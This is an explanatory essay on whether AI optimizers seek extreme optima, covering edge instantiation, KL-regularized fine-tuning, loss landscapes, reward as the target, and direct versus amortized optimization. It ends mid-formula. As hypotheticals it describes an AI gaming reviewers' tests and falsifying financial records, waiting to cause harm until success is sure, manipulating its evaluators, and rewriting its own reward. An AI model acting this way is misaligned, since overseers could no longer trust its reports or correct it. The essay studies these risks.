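# Whether practical AI optimizers search for extreme optima or stay close to where they start

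## What the dispute is about

An optimizer is a procedure that looks for options with a high score. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence rests on the claim that if people value something the score does not mention, an optimizer will often push that thing to an extreme. The best-known statement of this claim comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org. Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

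In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky credits Russell with the observation and names the tendency. The highest-scoring way to meet a formal goal tends to lie at an edge of the space of solutions, where it looks to a person like a bizarre instance of the goal or no instance at all. In one of his examples, an AI has the goal of making humans smile, which the researcher Bill Hibbard had suggested. The number of smiling faces is largest when each face is as small as possible, so the top-scoring outcome is a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. In another, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its score rises with every extra bucket. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, the best remaining plan may be to build other machines that carry the water.

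Yudkowsky argues that the danger depends on how widely a system searches. A system with few options may find only normal-looking solutions, then turn to extreme ones once it has more options to compare. He also argues that a single strongly optimizing stage in a system's thinking can be enough to create the danger, even if the system as a whole accepts any adequate solution. These claims are conjecture supported by thought experiments, and the entry itself presents the problem as a hypothesis.

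Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned part of the claim into a theorem. They model a world with several attributes, all of which a person values, and a robot whose score includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The robot changes the world without jumps, and its score approaches the highest value the constraints allow. Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could raise its score by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources for one that is scored, so the state would not be final.

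Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, where the designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, an even split gives 5 to each and a total of 20. An optimizer that counts only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those, nothing for the other two, and a total of 14.1. That loss is not catastrophic, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the missing attributes to their minimum need not be bad in itself. To show that the loss can grow without limit, they must also assume that the minimum is low enough and that acceptable states cannot have arbitrarily extreme values of any attribute.

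Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot takes only small steps but still reaches the extreme, because they assume that it keeps going until its score can barely rise any further. Critics of the larger argument would deny that this assumption holds for real systems. They point out that engineers build those systems through small adjustments, use penalties to keep them near a starting model, and let them plan with only limited search. Such systems should therefore rarely reach the extreme optima that the argument needs.

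Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a version of the objection based on the computational intractability of perfect maximization. She argues that any real system with something like a goal is therefore a "pseudo-agent", which tends to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes. It might work reliably in familiar conditions, but it should not be expected to find strange new ways to tidy the house. Grace does not claim that all systems will be like this. She describes a spectrum from a thermostat to something close to a maximizer, and guesses that the machine learning of 2022 produced systems nearer the reflex end, but adds that those systems were not the concern. Although perfect maximization is intractable, a system can still find a harmful option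 without examining every option.

### How training works

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Gradient descent is the usual method of setting them. It measures how badly the network does on some examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. It is a local optimizer, which improves its current solution in small steps without surveying distant alternatives. Argmax search, at the other extreme, compares all available options and takes the one with the highest score. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no computer could run in full, would work this way.

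Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behavior in small steps. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, usually a probability distribution. Lambert's (2026) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it settles on a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the temperature is below 70. For a language model, an action is a word or a whole reply, and the policy is the probability it gives to each possible one.

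The thermostat starts with a random policy, but developers of language models start with a network that has already learned to predict text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further toward a narrower aim. The starting model serves as the reference policy, also called the base policy.

Fine-tuning usually optimizes a proxy reward, a score that only approximates the true objective. The true objective is whatever the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Because nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, on people's judgments of which replies are better, and optimize the score it returns. Lambert describes this score as at best correlated with how well the fine-tuned model performs in use. Overoptimization occurs when training raises the proxy reward past the point where the true objective starts to fall.

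To limit overoptimization, developers commonly use a regularized optimizer, a procedure that trades score against distance from a chosen starting point. In the standard version described by Lambert, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy),

where β is a number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a reference Q it is the sum, over all possible outputs x, of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)), and its unit is the nat.

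A model with only two possible replies might give each a probability of 0.5 before fine-tuning, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. If the two distributions are swapped, it is 0.51. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so the term "KL distance", which practitioners often use, is loose, as Lambert notes. The direction that developers normally use penalizes the new policy most heavily for putting substantial probability on replies that the reference policy would almost never give.

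### Where the optimizing happens, and what counts as extreme

People arguing about "the optimizer" can mean different processes. One is training, which changes the model's weights and involves gradient descent and the KL penalty. Another is a selection step such as best-of-n, in which a program draws n replies from the model and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the weights. The trained model may also search by itself as it works on a task, generating possible plans, estimating where each would lead, and acting on the one that looks best.

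The objection that optimizers move in small steps is strongest for training. It does not necessarily apply to the plans a trained model makes, because a local training procedure can produce a system that searches widely. For example, a chess program may evaluate positions with a network trained by gradient descent and still compare millions of positions before each move. How far today's models do anything comparable is an empirical question.

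"Extreme" is equally ambiguous. It may mean that training has moved the weights a long way, that the outputs would have been improbable under the starting model, or that the outcome in the world is very unusual. KL divergence between policies measures only the change in output probabilities.

An optimizer can stay local in one of these senses without staying local in another. Renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output, while a slight change in the weights can change a decision that was already close. A reply of thirty random digits is harmless, though very improbable under almost any starting model. A one-line command to delete a directory is fairly ordinary text, since programmers type such commands every day, but an agent with access to a company's servers could do a great deal of damage with it. A KL penalty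 does little to discourage that command if the reference policy would often have produced it too.

Small divergences can add up over a long task. For a policy that makes a series of decisions, the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A shift from an even chance to 57 percent on a single two-way choice adds about 0.01 nats, and an observer would struggle to notice it. A thousand such shifts add up to about 10 nats. A model can therefore stay close to its reference policy at every step and still follow an overall course of action that the reference policy would very rarely have followed.

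### A toy example with 1,000 plans

Suppose a company wants fewer unhappy customers and scores 1,000 plans by how much they reduce recorded complaints. For 990 of the plans, the score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten plans remove the complaint form. Each has a true value of −20 and a scoring error of +40, which gives it a score of 20. These ten plans are exploits, ways to score highly that the designers did not intend and would reject.

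A full argmax reads the whole list and picks one of the ten exploits every time, for a true value of −20.

Best-of-10 draws ten plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. About 90 percent of the time, the draw contains no exploit and the chosen plan has an average true value of about 9.1. In the remaining 9.6 percent or so, it keeps an exploit. The overall average true value is 6.3, higher than the 4.75 the company would average by choosing one plan at random. With 100 draws from the same plans, scored by the same rule, an exploit turns up about 65 percent of the time and the average true value falls to about −9.6.

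A hill climber's result depends on how the list is arranged. Suppose neighboring plans differ in one detail, and the climber moves to a neighbor only if it scores higher. If it starts at a plan worth 5, on a slope that peaks at 8, it stops at 8 and never comes near an exploit. But the company could arrange the same plans so that each one on the slope has a slightly shorter complaint form than the last. Customers like shorter forms, so the true value rises with the score until the next small step removes the form. The climber takes that step too, because the score still goes up.

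A regularized optimizer can stay fairly close to its reference policy or choose exploits almost every time, depending on β, the strength of the regularization. If the reference policy gives every plan equal probability, the ten exploits start with a combined probability of 1 percent. The best trade-off between scoring well and staying close to the reference policy multiplies each plan's starting probability by an exponential of its score divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to one. This raises the exploits' combined probability to about 15 percent when β is 5 and to more than 99.9 percent when β is 1.

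*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example, a one-dimensional world where the state with the highest proxy value is the worst one for people. As optimization grows stronger, the probabilities jump around at first and then concentrate on that state. In both this example and the list of plans, the disaster scores highest by design. A real proxy reward may or may not score a disaster highest.

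## The argument that training only climbs the nearest hill

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares training to a hill climber that stops at the nearest peak. He argues that advanced AI will therefore probably not turn into what he calls a fanatical maximizer, a system that pushes one fixed goal as far as it will go by any means.

titotal describes machine learning as efficient trial and error. With billions of parameters, it is impractical to test every setting to find the best one, the global maximum, so training finds a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score. Random jumps can lead to a better peak, and some methods start with large jumps and gradually shrink them, but none guarantees the highest peak. How far developers search depends on the time and resources that further search would take. He imagines asking two systems for the most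 appealing storefront color. One spends a few days on customer data and suggests light green, while the other spends a year finding an exact shade that is 2 percent more appealing. Most customers would prefer the quick answer.

titotal then applies the argument to harm. In his example, a factory AI that earns reward for making red paint discovers that cutting off a security guard's arm produces a lot of red liquid. Its output rises briefly, and then its owners delete it. He plots the AI's eventual reward against the number of people it harms. The curve starts with a low peak, "mount nefarious", where small, hidden harms increase reward. It then drops into "deletion valley", where a system that kills a hundred people, or a million, loses everything because people shut it down. The curve rises again, to its highest peak, only where the system defeats humanity altogether. A training process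 that keeps whatever currently works would never cross the valley to reach that peak.

titotal also expects this history to shape what a system learns. He thinks it would acquire a rule against killing more than some number of people, because that rule is simpler than the same rule with an exception for killing everyone. It would also learn to accept being switched off.

He assumes that AI progress is fairly gradual and that taking over the world is not trivially easy. Without these assumptions, a system might jump straight from harmless to unstoppable. He also accepts that people could fill in the valley themselves. A dictator might reward an AI for winning wars with ever larger death tolls, or a company might overlook crimes that raise its share price.

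### Hills with billions of dimensions

titotal warns his readers not to generalize too much from a drawing with one parameter. Research on neural networks gives good reasons for the warning. This research usually plots loss, the error that training lowers, so good solutions lie at the bottom of valleys instead of on peaks.

With one parameter, gradient descent gets stuck wherever both directions lead up. With two, a point can be a low point in one direction and a high point in another, like the middle of a horse's saddle. The function 5x² − y² has such a point at zero. The surface is level there, but a small step along y leads down. To trap gradient descent, a level point has to curve upward in every direction. If the curvature in each direction were an independent coin flip, about one level point in a million would do so with 20 parameters, and practically none would with millions of parameters.

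The coin flips are a crude model, but Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from statistical physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In randomly generated error functions with many variables, level points with high error almost always have some way down, and local minima mostly have an error close to the lowest possible. Tests on small networks trained on shrunken images of digits and objects matched the theory's prediction that the higher the error at a level point, the larger the share of directions that lead down. They also found nearly flat ground around these points, where gradient descent can slow so much that it seems to have reached a minimum.

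This weakens the idea that training gets stuck at mediocre solutions. It does not show that training finds harmful ones, since a digit classifier with almost the lowest possible error is just a good digit classifier.

Good solutions that look isolated can also be connected by a path of other good solutions. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights, then measured the error along the straight line between their trained weights. For one type of network, on pictures in ten classes, test error in the middle of the line reached 90 percent, which is no better than guessing. They then gave the path a single bend. Keeping both ends fixed, they repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend in the direction that lowered the loss there. Training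 loss and test error stayed almost constant along the resulting path.

Combining the predictions of an endpoint with those of a network 40 percent of the way along the path worked as well as combining the two endpoints, so the networks along the path were not just relabeled copies of the endpoint. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multidimensional regions of low loss, not just paths, that join many independently trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) cautions that studies of independently trained networks remain few and mostly empirical.

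Even if a path exists, training may not follow it. Garipov and colleagues needed both endpoints before they could look for one. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) observes that ordinary training settles near one minimum and rarely explores these paths. It attributes this to the valley usually getting narrower away from the minimum. Training estimates each step from a random sample of examples, so the weights jitter. Where the valley is narrow, the jitter keeps moving them up the walls, which on the whole pushes them back toward the wider part, even though the floor is nearly level.

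Fine-tuning seems to stay even closer to its starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that loss rises much less along the straight line between two models' weights when both were fine-tuned from the same starting model than when they were trained independently. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the barrier between pairs of models fine-tuned from the same start, meaning the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its ends. The barrier grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration. The study used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, and this probably explains part of the result.

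Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, adds a historical reason to expect training to stay local. In March 2023 he listed methods that seemed more powerful and that researchers had already tried, including networks that edit their own weights, learned optimizers that optimize themselves, and automated searches for better optimizers. He argued that most of them did not work very well, so the field kept its simpler methods. At least up to that date, the record supports his claim about how developers set weights. It is less relevant to search by a trained model, because that does not require a new way of training.

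The choice of local optimizer can affect where training ends up. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), which compares the widely used optimizer AdamW with the newer Muon, gives a mathematical example in which different optimizers settle in separate low-loss regions with a barrier of higher loss between them.

All these studies measure loss on fixed data, whereas titotal's deletion valley concerns reward, which depends on how a system acts. Reward surfaces can be rougher. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted them for a range of reinforcement learning environments and found that many had steep cliffs along the estimated direction of increasing reward. These cliffs might explain why an agent's performance sometimes collapses suddenly during training. They are the closest measured analogue of deletion valley, but a sudden drop isn't evidence of a higher peak beyond it.

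Training therefore looks local in that it settles in one region without exploring the others. This is not enough to support titotal's conclusion, which is about what the trained system will do.

### What a system can do without having tried it

The horizontal axis of titotal's graph starts as a parameter of the model, but partway through his argument it becomes the number of people harmed. Training changes the parameters, and a small change in parameters may produce a large change in harm.

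Suppose a system attempts harm only when it is almost certain to succeed. It never gets that chance in training, so it behaves like a harmless system and earns the same reward. It therefore never enters the valley of lower reward, and its training record looks the same as the harmless system's.

Much milder cases are familiar. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) discusses image classifiers that rely on an object's background and others that rely on its shape, and cites findings that models trained on the same task can perform very differently on new data. titotal gives the example of an apple picker trained on red apples, which may learn to pick red things and would then keep doing so in a field of green apples. He uses the example to show that a trained system does not go on maximizing its score in new surroundings, but it also shows that a system can carry a strategy into situations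 where training never tested it.

A planning system can also assess the far side of a valley without crossing it first. A chess program will give up its queen if it calculates that checkmate follows, even though losing a queen is usually bad. The program only needs to predict the later positions well enough.

titotal's answer to the patient system would be that a plain rule against killing is simpler, and so easier to learn, than a rule with an exception. That may be true, but it is a guess about how networks generalize, and he offers no experiment for it. Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, has described a case that points the other way. A model writes code that works only on the tests its reviewers run, and it also alters financial records to make its profits look larger. The reviewers notice the code and penalize it. They miss the records, so the model earns reward for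 altering them. Cotra expects training like this to teach a mixture of things, including some general aversion to deception and some preference for the kinds that reviewers overlook.

Deleting a harmful system also differs from a training step because it changes no weights. It affects later systems only if developers act on what happened, which they almost certainly would after an obvious crime. Under titotal's two assumptions, deletion valley should create strong pressure against the kinds of open harm that people detect and earlier systems have had a chance to try. The pressure is much weaker against harm that people miss and plans that no earlier system could have carried out.

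### Whether training produces a system that seeks reward

A separate version of the objection concerns a trained system's goals. Pope points out that GPT-3, an early large language model, was heavily optimized to lower its loss, yet it does not act as if low loss were its goal. He argues that if it could choose its own training text, it would not default to whatever was easiest to predict.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He does not expect training to produce such agents by default, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action.

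Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those moments are mostly about trash, so training reinforces those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button controls its training. By then, Turner argues, it is already pursuing clean floors, and pressing the button itself would train it to pursue button presses and leave the trash where it is.

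Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that real agents do not meet the theorems' conditions. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent will leave many actions untried, possibly including seizing the button.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He accepted that gradient descent will not find optimal policies, but thought it could find reward-seeking ones. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to score higher than simply trying to complete the task. He thought this could happen without unusual exploration, because unless the reward is perfect, ordinary training will include cases where the action that earns the most reward is not the one that best completes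 the task.

This could happen gradually. Suppose a grader misjudges 5 of every 100 tasks. A model that gives slight weight to what the grader will probably think can score higher on some of those five and lose nothing on the other 95. Training then increases that weight, and the next increase raises the score again, so the model never has to get worse before it gets better.

Turner answered that a higher score may give a reason to expect a change, but it doesn't explain how the change happens. He also argued that reinforcement learning, unlike training on correct answers, updates a system only on the actions it tries. So the disagreement depends partly on whether a model already considers its grader before reinforcement learning begins. Turner no longer endorses his earlier argument that reward-seeking thoughts would arise too late to become central, because language models learn about reward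 from the text they first train on. He considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. In support, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model in stages to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also distinguishes reward optimization from cases where a model finds an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. This distinction is useful for predicting a model's goals, but it matters less for whether optimization reaches exploits, since a model can write code that cheats a test even if reward is not its goal.

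The choice of algorithm matters too. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without a model of what its actions will lead to. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the pseudonymous writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, a program that searches ahead for winning moves in board games, is hard to describe without treating reward as its target.

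In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra proposes an experiment that could help settle the matter. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red. They would then predict that rewarding the model for approaching red objects would lead it to do something else, such as approach purple ones, and train it to test the prediction. If such predictions often came true in different domains, that would be good evidence that gradient descent fails to find rewarded uses of abilities a model already has.

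Turner's confidence depends on the kind of training. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argues that nobody should expect a scheming AI from pretraining and light fine-tuning alone. A commenter asked about instead training a powerful system with long chains of reasoning for a very long time on tasks graded by their outcomes. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it in a broad form, but he did not think it obvious that disaster would follow by default.

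## The argument that capable planners need not search for the top-scoring plan

A trained system that can plan might reach strategies that its training never rewarded. Critics of the extreme-optimizer picture respond that an agent can plan well without looking for the plan with the highest possible score, and that a capable agent would have good reasons not to look for it.

### Direct and amortized optimization

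Beren Millidge supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which came out of his work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Direct optimization means choosing an action by evaluating candidates against an objective at the time of choice. Amortized optimization means learning in advance a mapping from situations to good answers, then applying it without a new search. It is called amortized because the large amount of computation used for learning is spread over many later uses.

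Suppose a courier has eight stops. A direct optimizer can compare all 40,320 possible orders and return the shortest. With twelve stops, this takes far longer because there are about 479 million orders. An amortized optimizer first needs solved examples to learn from. If a solver takes ten seconds for each of 100,000 delivery lists, producing the examples takes about twelve days. A network trained on them might then suggest a route in a hundredth of a second, so the method would start to save time after roughly 100,000 new lists, leaving aside training time. However, its routes are guesses based on the examples, and they may be poor in a city unlike any of those.

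Millidge states the distinction for a statistical problem, where the aim is to infer an unknown quantity θ from an observation x. His formula for direct optimization is

θ\*direct = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)].

"Argmin" picks whatever makes the expression after it smallest. The model p(x, θ) gives the probability of each combination of observation and unknown quantity, and q is an adjustable estimate of what x reveals about θ. The computer repeats the whole minimization for every new x. The amortized formula is

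θ\*amortized = argmin over φ of E[L(θ\*, f_φ(x))].

Here f_φ is a network with weights φ, θ\* is the known solution for an example, L measures how far the network's output is from that solution, and E is the average over the examples. After training, the network computes a solution for a new x in a single pass.

One commenter found this notation confusing because the second minimization returns weights φ rather than a solution θ. The commenter suggested a simpler version for a system that must choose an output. A direct optimizer returns the y in A that minimizes L(y), where A is the set of options it can explore. More computing power can enlarge A, as when a chess program looks further ahead. An amortized optimizer returns f_φ(x), with φ already fixed by training.

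Millidge argues that extra computation affects the two kinds of optimizer differently. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to its problem, which may look nothing like its earlier behavior, whereas an amortized optimizer only gets closer to the distribution of solutions that its data supports. If that distribution assigns little probability to unsafe outcomes, more computation should make the system safer. The main danger would then be misgeneralization, where the network wrongly assigns probability to dangerous behavior.

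His example is asking a language model to write a textbook from the year 2100 that contains the solution to AI alignment. The training data contains no such book, only people speculating about what one might say, so a better model of the data would produce better imitations of that speculation. By contrast, a chess program that searches can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

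This fits Turner's argument that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. But Millidge says that for direct optimizers, reward "is very much the optimization target".

He also expects amortized systems to improve predictably, because their errors have so far fallen along smooth curves as models and datasets grew. A commenter doubted that this helps with safety, because those curves describe data similar to the training data. Nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet, so it is hard to predict how quickly its mistakes in them will decline.

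### Systems that do both

Few practical systems rely purely on direct optimization. Millidge says it does very well in narrow, known domains such as board games but struggles when there are many possible actions, outcomes are partly random, or the agent cannot see everything that matters. One commenter added that small errors in a long plan grow quickly until the predictions are nearly useless, so working controllers act, observe the result and plan again. These errors limit how far ahead a detailed plan is useful, but an agent that keeps replanning can still pursue a distant goal.

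Engineers therefore combine the methods. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, searches through possible moves, using learned networks to guide which moves it examines and to estimate how good a position is without playing the game to the end. Millidge cites cognitive science research suggesting that people also combine the methods, relying on habit in familiar tasks or under mental load and planning more deliberately when a task is new and they have the energy. He treats a language model's written reasoning as a basic form of this deliberate planning. His best guess is that advanced AI will be a hybrid and mostly amortized, though he says he is highly uncertain.

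Hybrids make it harder to say what a system is optimizing. In reply to the objection about AlphaZero, Turner accepted that a system optimizes for reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on reward, but he denied that this describes AlphaZero as a whole.

The comments on the Conjecture post raise two problems for the claim that amortized systems stay close to their data. The first is that a network trained to produce good answers might learn to search for them internally, if that is the best way to find them. Millidge raises this possibility himself but thinks current designs make powerful internal search difficult, because each pass through a network has a fixed length and cannot easily branch and repeat. One commenter considers this too confident, since nobody knows what search inside a network would require. The second problem comes from another commenter, who replies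 that a network can behave as if it had a goal by following learned rules of thumb, without searching.

The fixed length of a pass limits a model less when it can read its own earlier output, because each pass can continue the work of the last. Millidge notes that passing information forward is almost the entire point of a scratchpad. Developers can also write a program that generates options with a model and compares them. Either way, an amortized network becomes part of a direct optimizer.

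The training data can also come from wide search. A commenter pointed out that developers with more computing power would mostly use it to give a reinforcement learning agent more experience. If exploration reaches the solutions a direct optimizer would have found, including the bad ones, the amortized agent learns to produce them. Removing the bad solutions from the data could be as hard as keeping a search away from them.

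For example, with the list of 1,000 plans, best-of-100 picks an exploit about 65 percent of the time, so a network trained to imitate its picks would propose exploits at about the same rate, up from 1 percent. Drawing just three plans from the new network and keeping the highest-scoring one would give an exploit in about 96 percent of cases. AlphaZero repeats a similar cycle, training its network to imitate the moves its search selects and then using the improved network to search again. Amortized optimization stays close to its data, but that is reassuring only if the data did not come from a wide search against a flawed score.

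### Why a full search selects for the evaluator's mistakes

In 2022, Turner and Garrett Baker argued that comparing all possible plans is a bad way to plan, even for an agent with enormous computing power. They mainly criticize the argmax planner, of which AIXI is the ideal form. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, giving more weight to shorter programs. It uses these programs to predict the reward from every possible course of action, then takes the first step of the best one. There are infinitely many such programs, and even an agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans to compare.

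Their argument rests on the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to have overestimated it. Suppose all options are equally good, but each estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring option will be overestimated by about 1.5 if there are ten options, 3.2 if there are 1,000, and 4.9 if there are a million.

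Wide search can still help despite the curse. If the options' true values vary as much as the errors do, the winner of 1,000 has an estimate about 4.6 above average and a true value about 2.3 above average. The chooser will be disappointed but will still get a much better option than a random pick, and searching a million options would do better still. Halving every estimate's distance from the average would remove the disappointment. The researchers who named the curse proposed a correction of this kind, and Turner and Baker reply that it works only if the assumptions about values and errors are right. A very wide search would tend to find the places where those assumptions are badly wrong.

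Turner and Baker also acknowledge that the curse varies in severity. A researcher who compares three projects while in a bad mood may reject the best one, which is a tolerable mistake. They expect disaster only when the search covers an enormous range of plans, because some of those plans will affect the evaluator.

Suppose the goal is to make diamonds, and the evaluator is a group of enhanced people who spend 5,000 years considering each plan. People can be manipulated, so among all possible plans there is probably one whose contents impair their thinking and make them give it a huge score. If the evaluator instead counts the diamond crystals that a model predicts will exist in 100 years, the search may find a plan for which the model's prediction is badly wrong. Turner and Baker doubted that anyone could fix these problems by accepting any plan that scores above a threshold (a satisficer)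 or by choosing randomly among the top-ranked plans from a trusted distribution (a quantilizer).

In a sequel, Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90 percent confident that this holds even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. These are subjective estimates. He conceded that an evaluator that gives a high score to one exactly specified action and zero to everything else leaves nothing to exploit, and that the problem is manageable when the set of actions is small enough. His argument therefore applies to agents that must find good plans their designers could not have written down.

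### Evaluating plans without seeking high evaluations

Turner and Baker's answer is to build an agent that cares about the outcome itself. They imagine a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can make him care about plans that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (the "evaluation-child"), or about working hard and behaving well (the "value-child").

Both boys behave well at first. As evaluation-child learns more about his mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her favor plans that keep him near the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time in the gym. When he becomes far more intelligent, he finds that if he draws strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, his model of his mother returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child is not interested in this plan because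 it involves no hard work.

Value-child still evaluates plans. In the sequel, Turner describes him joining friends at school who are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in math class, looks for a way to avoid this, and walks off after asking one of them about the homework. He has compared possible futures and chosen one, but his aim was to pay attention in class, and finding a high-scoring plan was only a means to that. Turner makes the same distinction between a man who considers five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, and a man whose only goal in life is to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

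The distinction is about an agent's motives and doesn't specify how developers score the agent during training. It also covers more than tampering, because evaluation-child can look for inputs on which his model of his mother is wrong without altering her brain.

Turner expects capable agents to resemble value-child because comparing all plans wastes computation, first on finding plans that would fool the agent and then on defending against them. A sensible agent chooses which plans to think about and for how long, and it avoids lines of thought likely to mislead it. One critic replied that an agent that gives up argmax would lose to an equally well-resourced agent that keeps it. Turner thinks the argmax agent would lose, because it has to put so much effort into protecting itself from its own search.

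The user tailcalled pointed out that value-child might read about brain surgery, conclude that an operation would make him more hardworking, and die after asking a friend to perform it. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, but said he was only claiming that the boy does not go looking for mistakes. He also accepted that one part of an agent might exploit another. For example, a person who wants a golden laptop may dwell on how buying it would help the economy, until the purchase appeals to their generosity.

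Turner's concession to tailcalled limits what we can conclude from the distinction. The company in the example of 1,000 plans doesn't want to fool its own scoring rule, but if it picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, it still ends up with one that exploits the rule most of the time. Good motives protect an agent only if they change which plans it considers or help it recognize a bad plan that scores well.

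### The argument over adversarial robustness

The same disagreement appeared in early 2023 on the online forum LessWrong, after a user asked whether the safety properties of powerful AI need to be adversarially robust. A property is adversarially robust if it holds even for inputs chosen to break it. The user saw why a public chatbot needs this, since some people try to break it, but could not see who the adversary would be for an AI acting alone.

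One commenter, the main defender of robustness in the thread, answered that the adversary is the agent's own planning. In the defender's example, one network proposes actions, another predicts their outcomes and a third estimates the value of each outcome. The agent searches through the possibilities and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the third network greatly overestimates the value of some strange outcome, the search is likely to find it, whether or not anyone intended this. Another participant compared the problem to a role-playing game in which players discover that the rules let them make an enormous explosive from bread, garlic and a healing potion. The players mean no harm, but they ruin the battles the organizer planned.

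The defender exempted the language models of the time, arguing that they had no planning module. That reasoning would not apply to a model that compares plans before it acts.

A skeptic who shared Turner's view replied that planning is a tool the whole agent uses for its own purposes. People build on strategies that have worked before, rather than evaluating every conceivable plan and accepting whichever scores highest. They would distrust a plan designed to look as convincing as possible.

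The two then argued about an agent trained to acquire diamonds. They supposed that it values "Liemonds", fakes that are far easier to make in bulk, as highly as real diamonds. The skeptic thought that the agent would study how diamonds form or visit jewelers, because training had reinforced such steps. On this view, nothing in its research would lead it to Liemonds, and each real diamond it found would strengthen the same habits. The defender thought that any agent of human-level intelligence would discover that it could make Liemonds instead. The defender's example was that people who value saving lives have thought of freezing heads so that the minds could later run on computers, although nothing like this existed when human values evolved.

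The defender also argued that an agent that can think of making money by opening a restaurant or a print shop can think of printing counterfeit bills. A smart agent, the defender said, will "generate and compare multiple plans" before it acts. The skeptic accepted that the agent would think of counterfeiting but denied that it would want to do it.

They also disagreed about what training does to a habit of trying strange tricks. The defender imagined an agent that finds an error in its value estimates about once every 100 training steps. Each discovery rewards the habit, and then training corrects the estimate. The correction changes the network that estimates value, but the habit is in the network that chooses actions, so it is never penalized. The skeptic replied that ordinary diamond-seeking habits keep earning reward in the meantime, so the tricks gradually lose influence. Neither offered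 an experiment showing which effect is larger.

They came closest to agreement when they wrote down exact designs. The defender proposed an agent that chooses a possible history of the world, h, including its own action, with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

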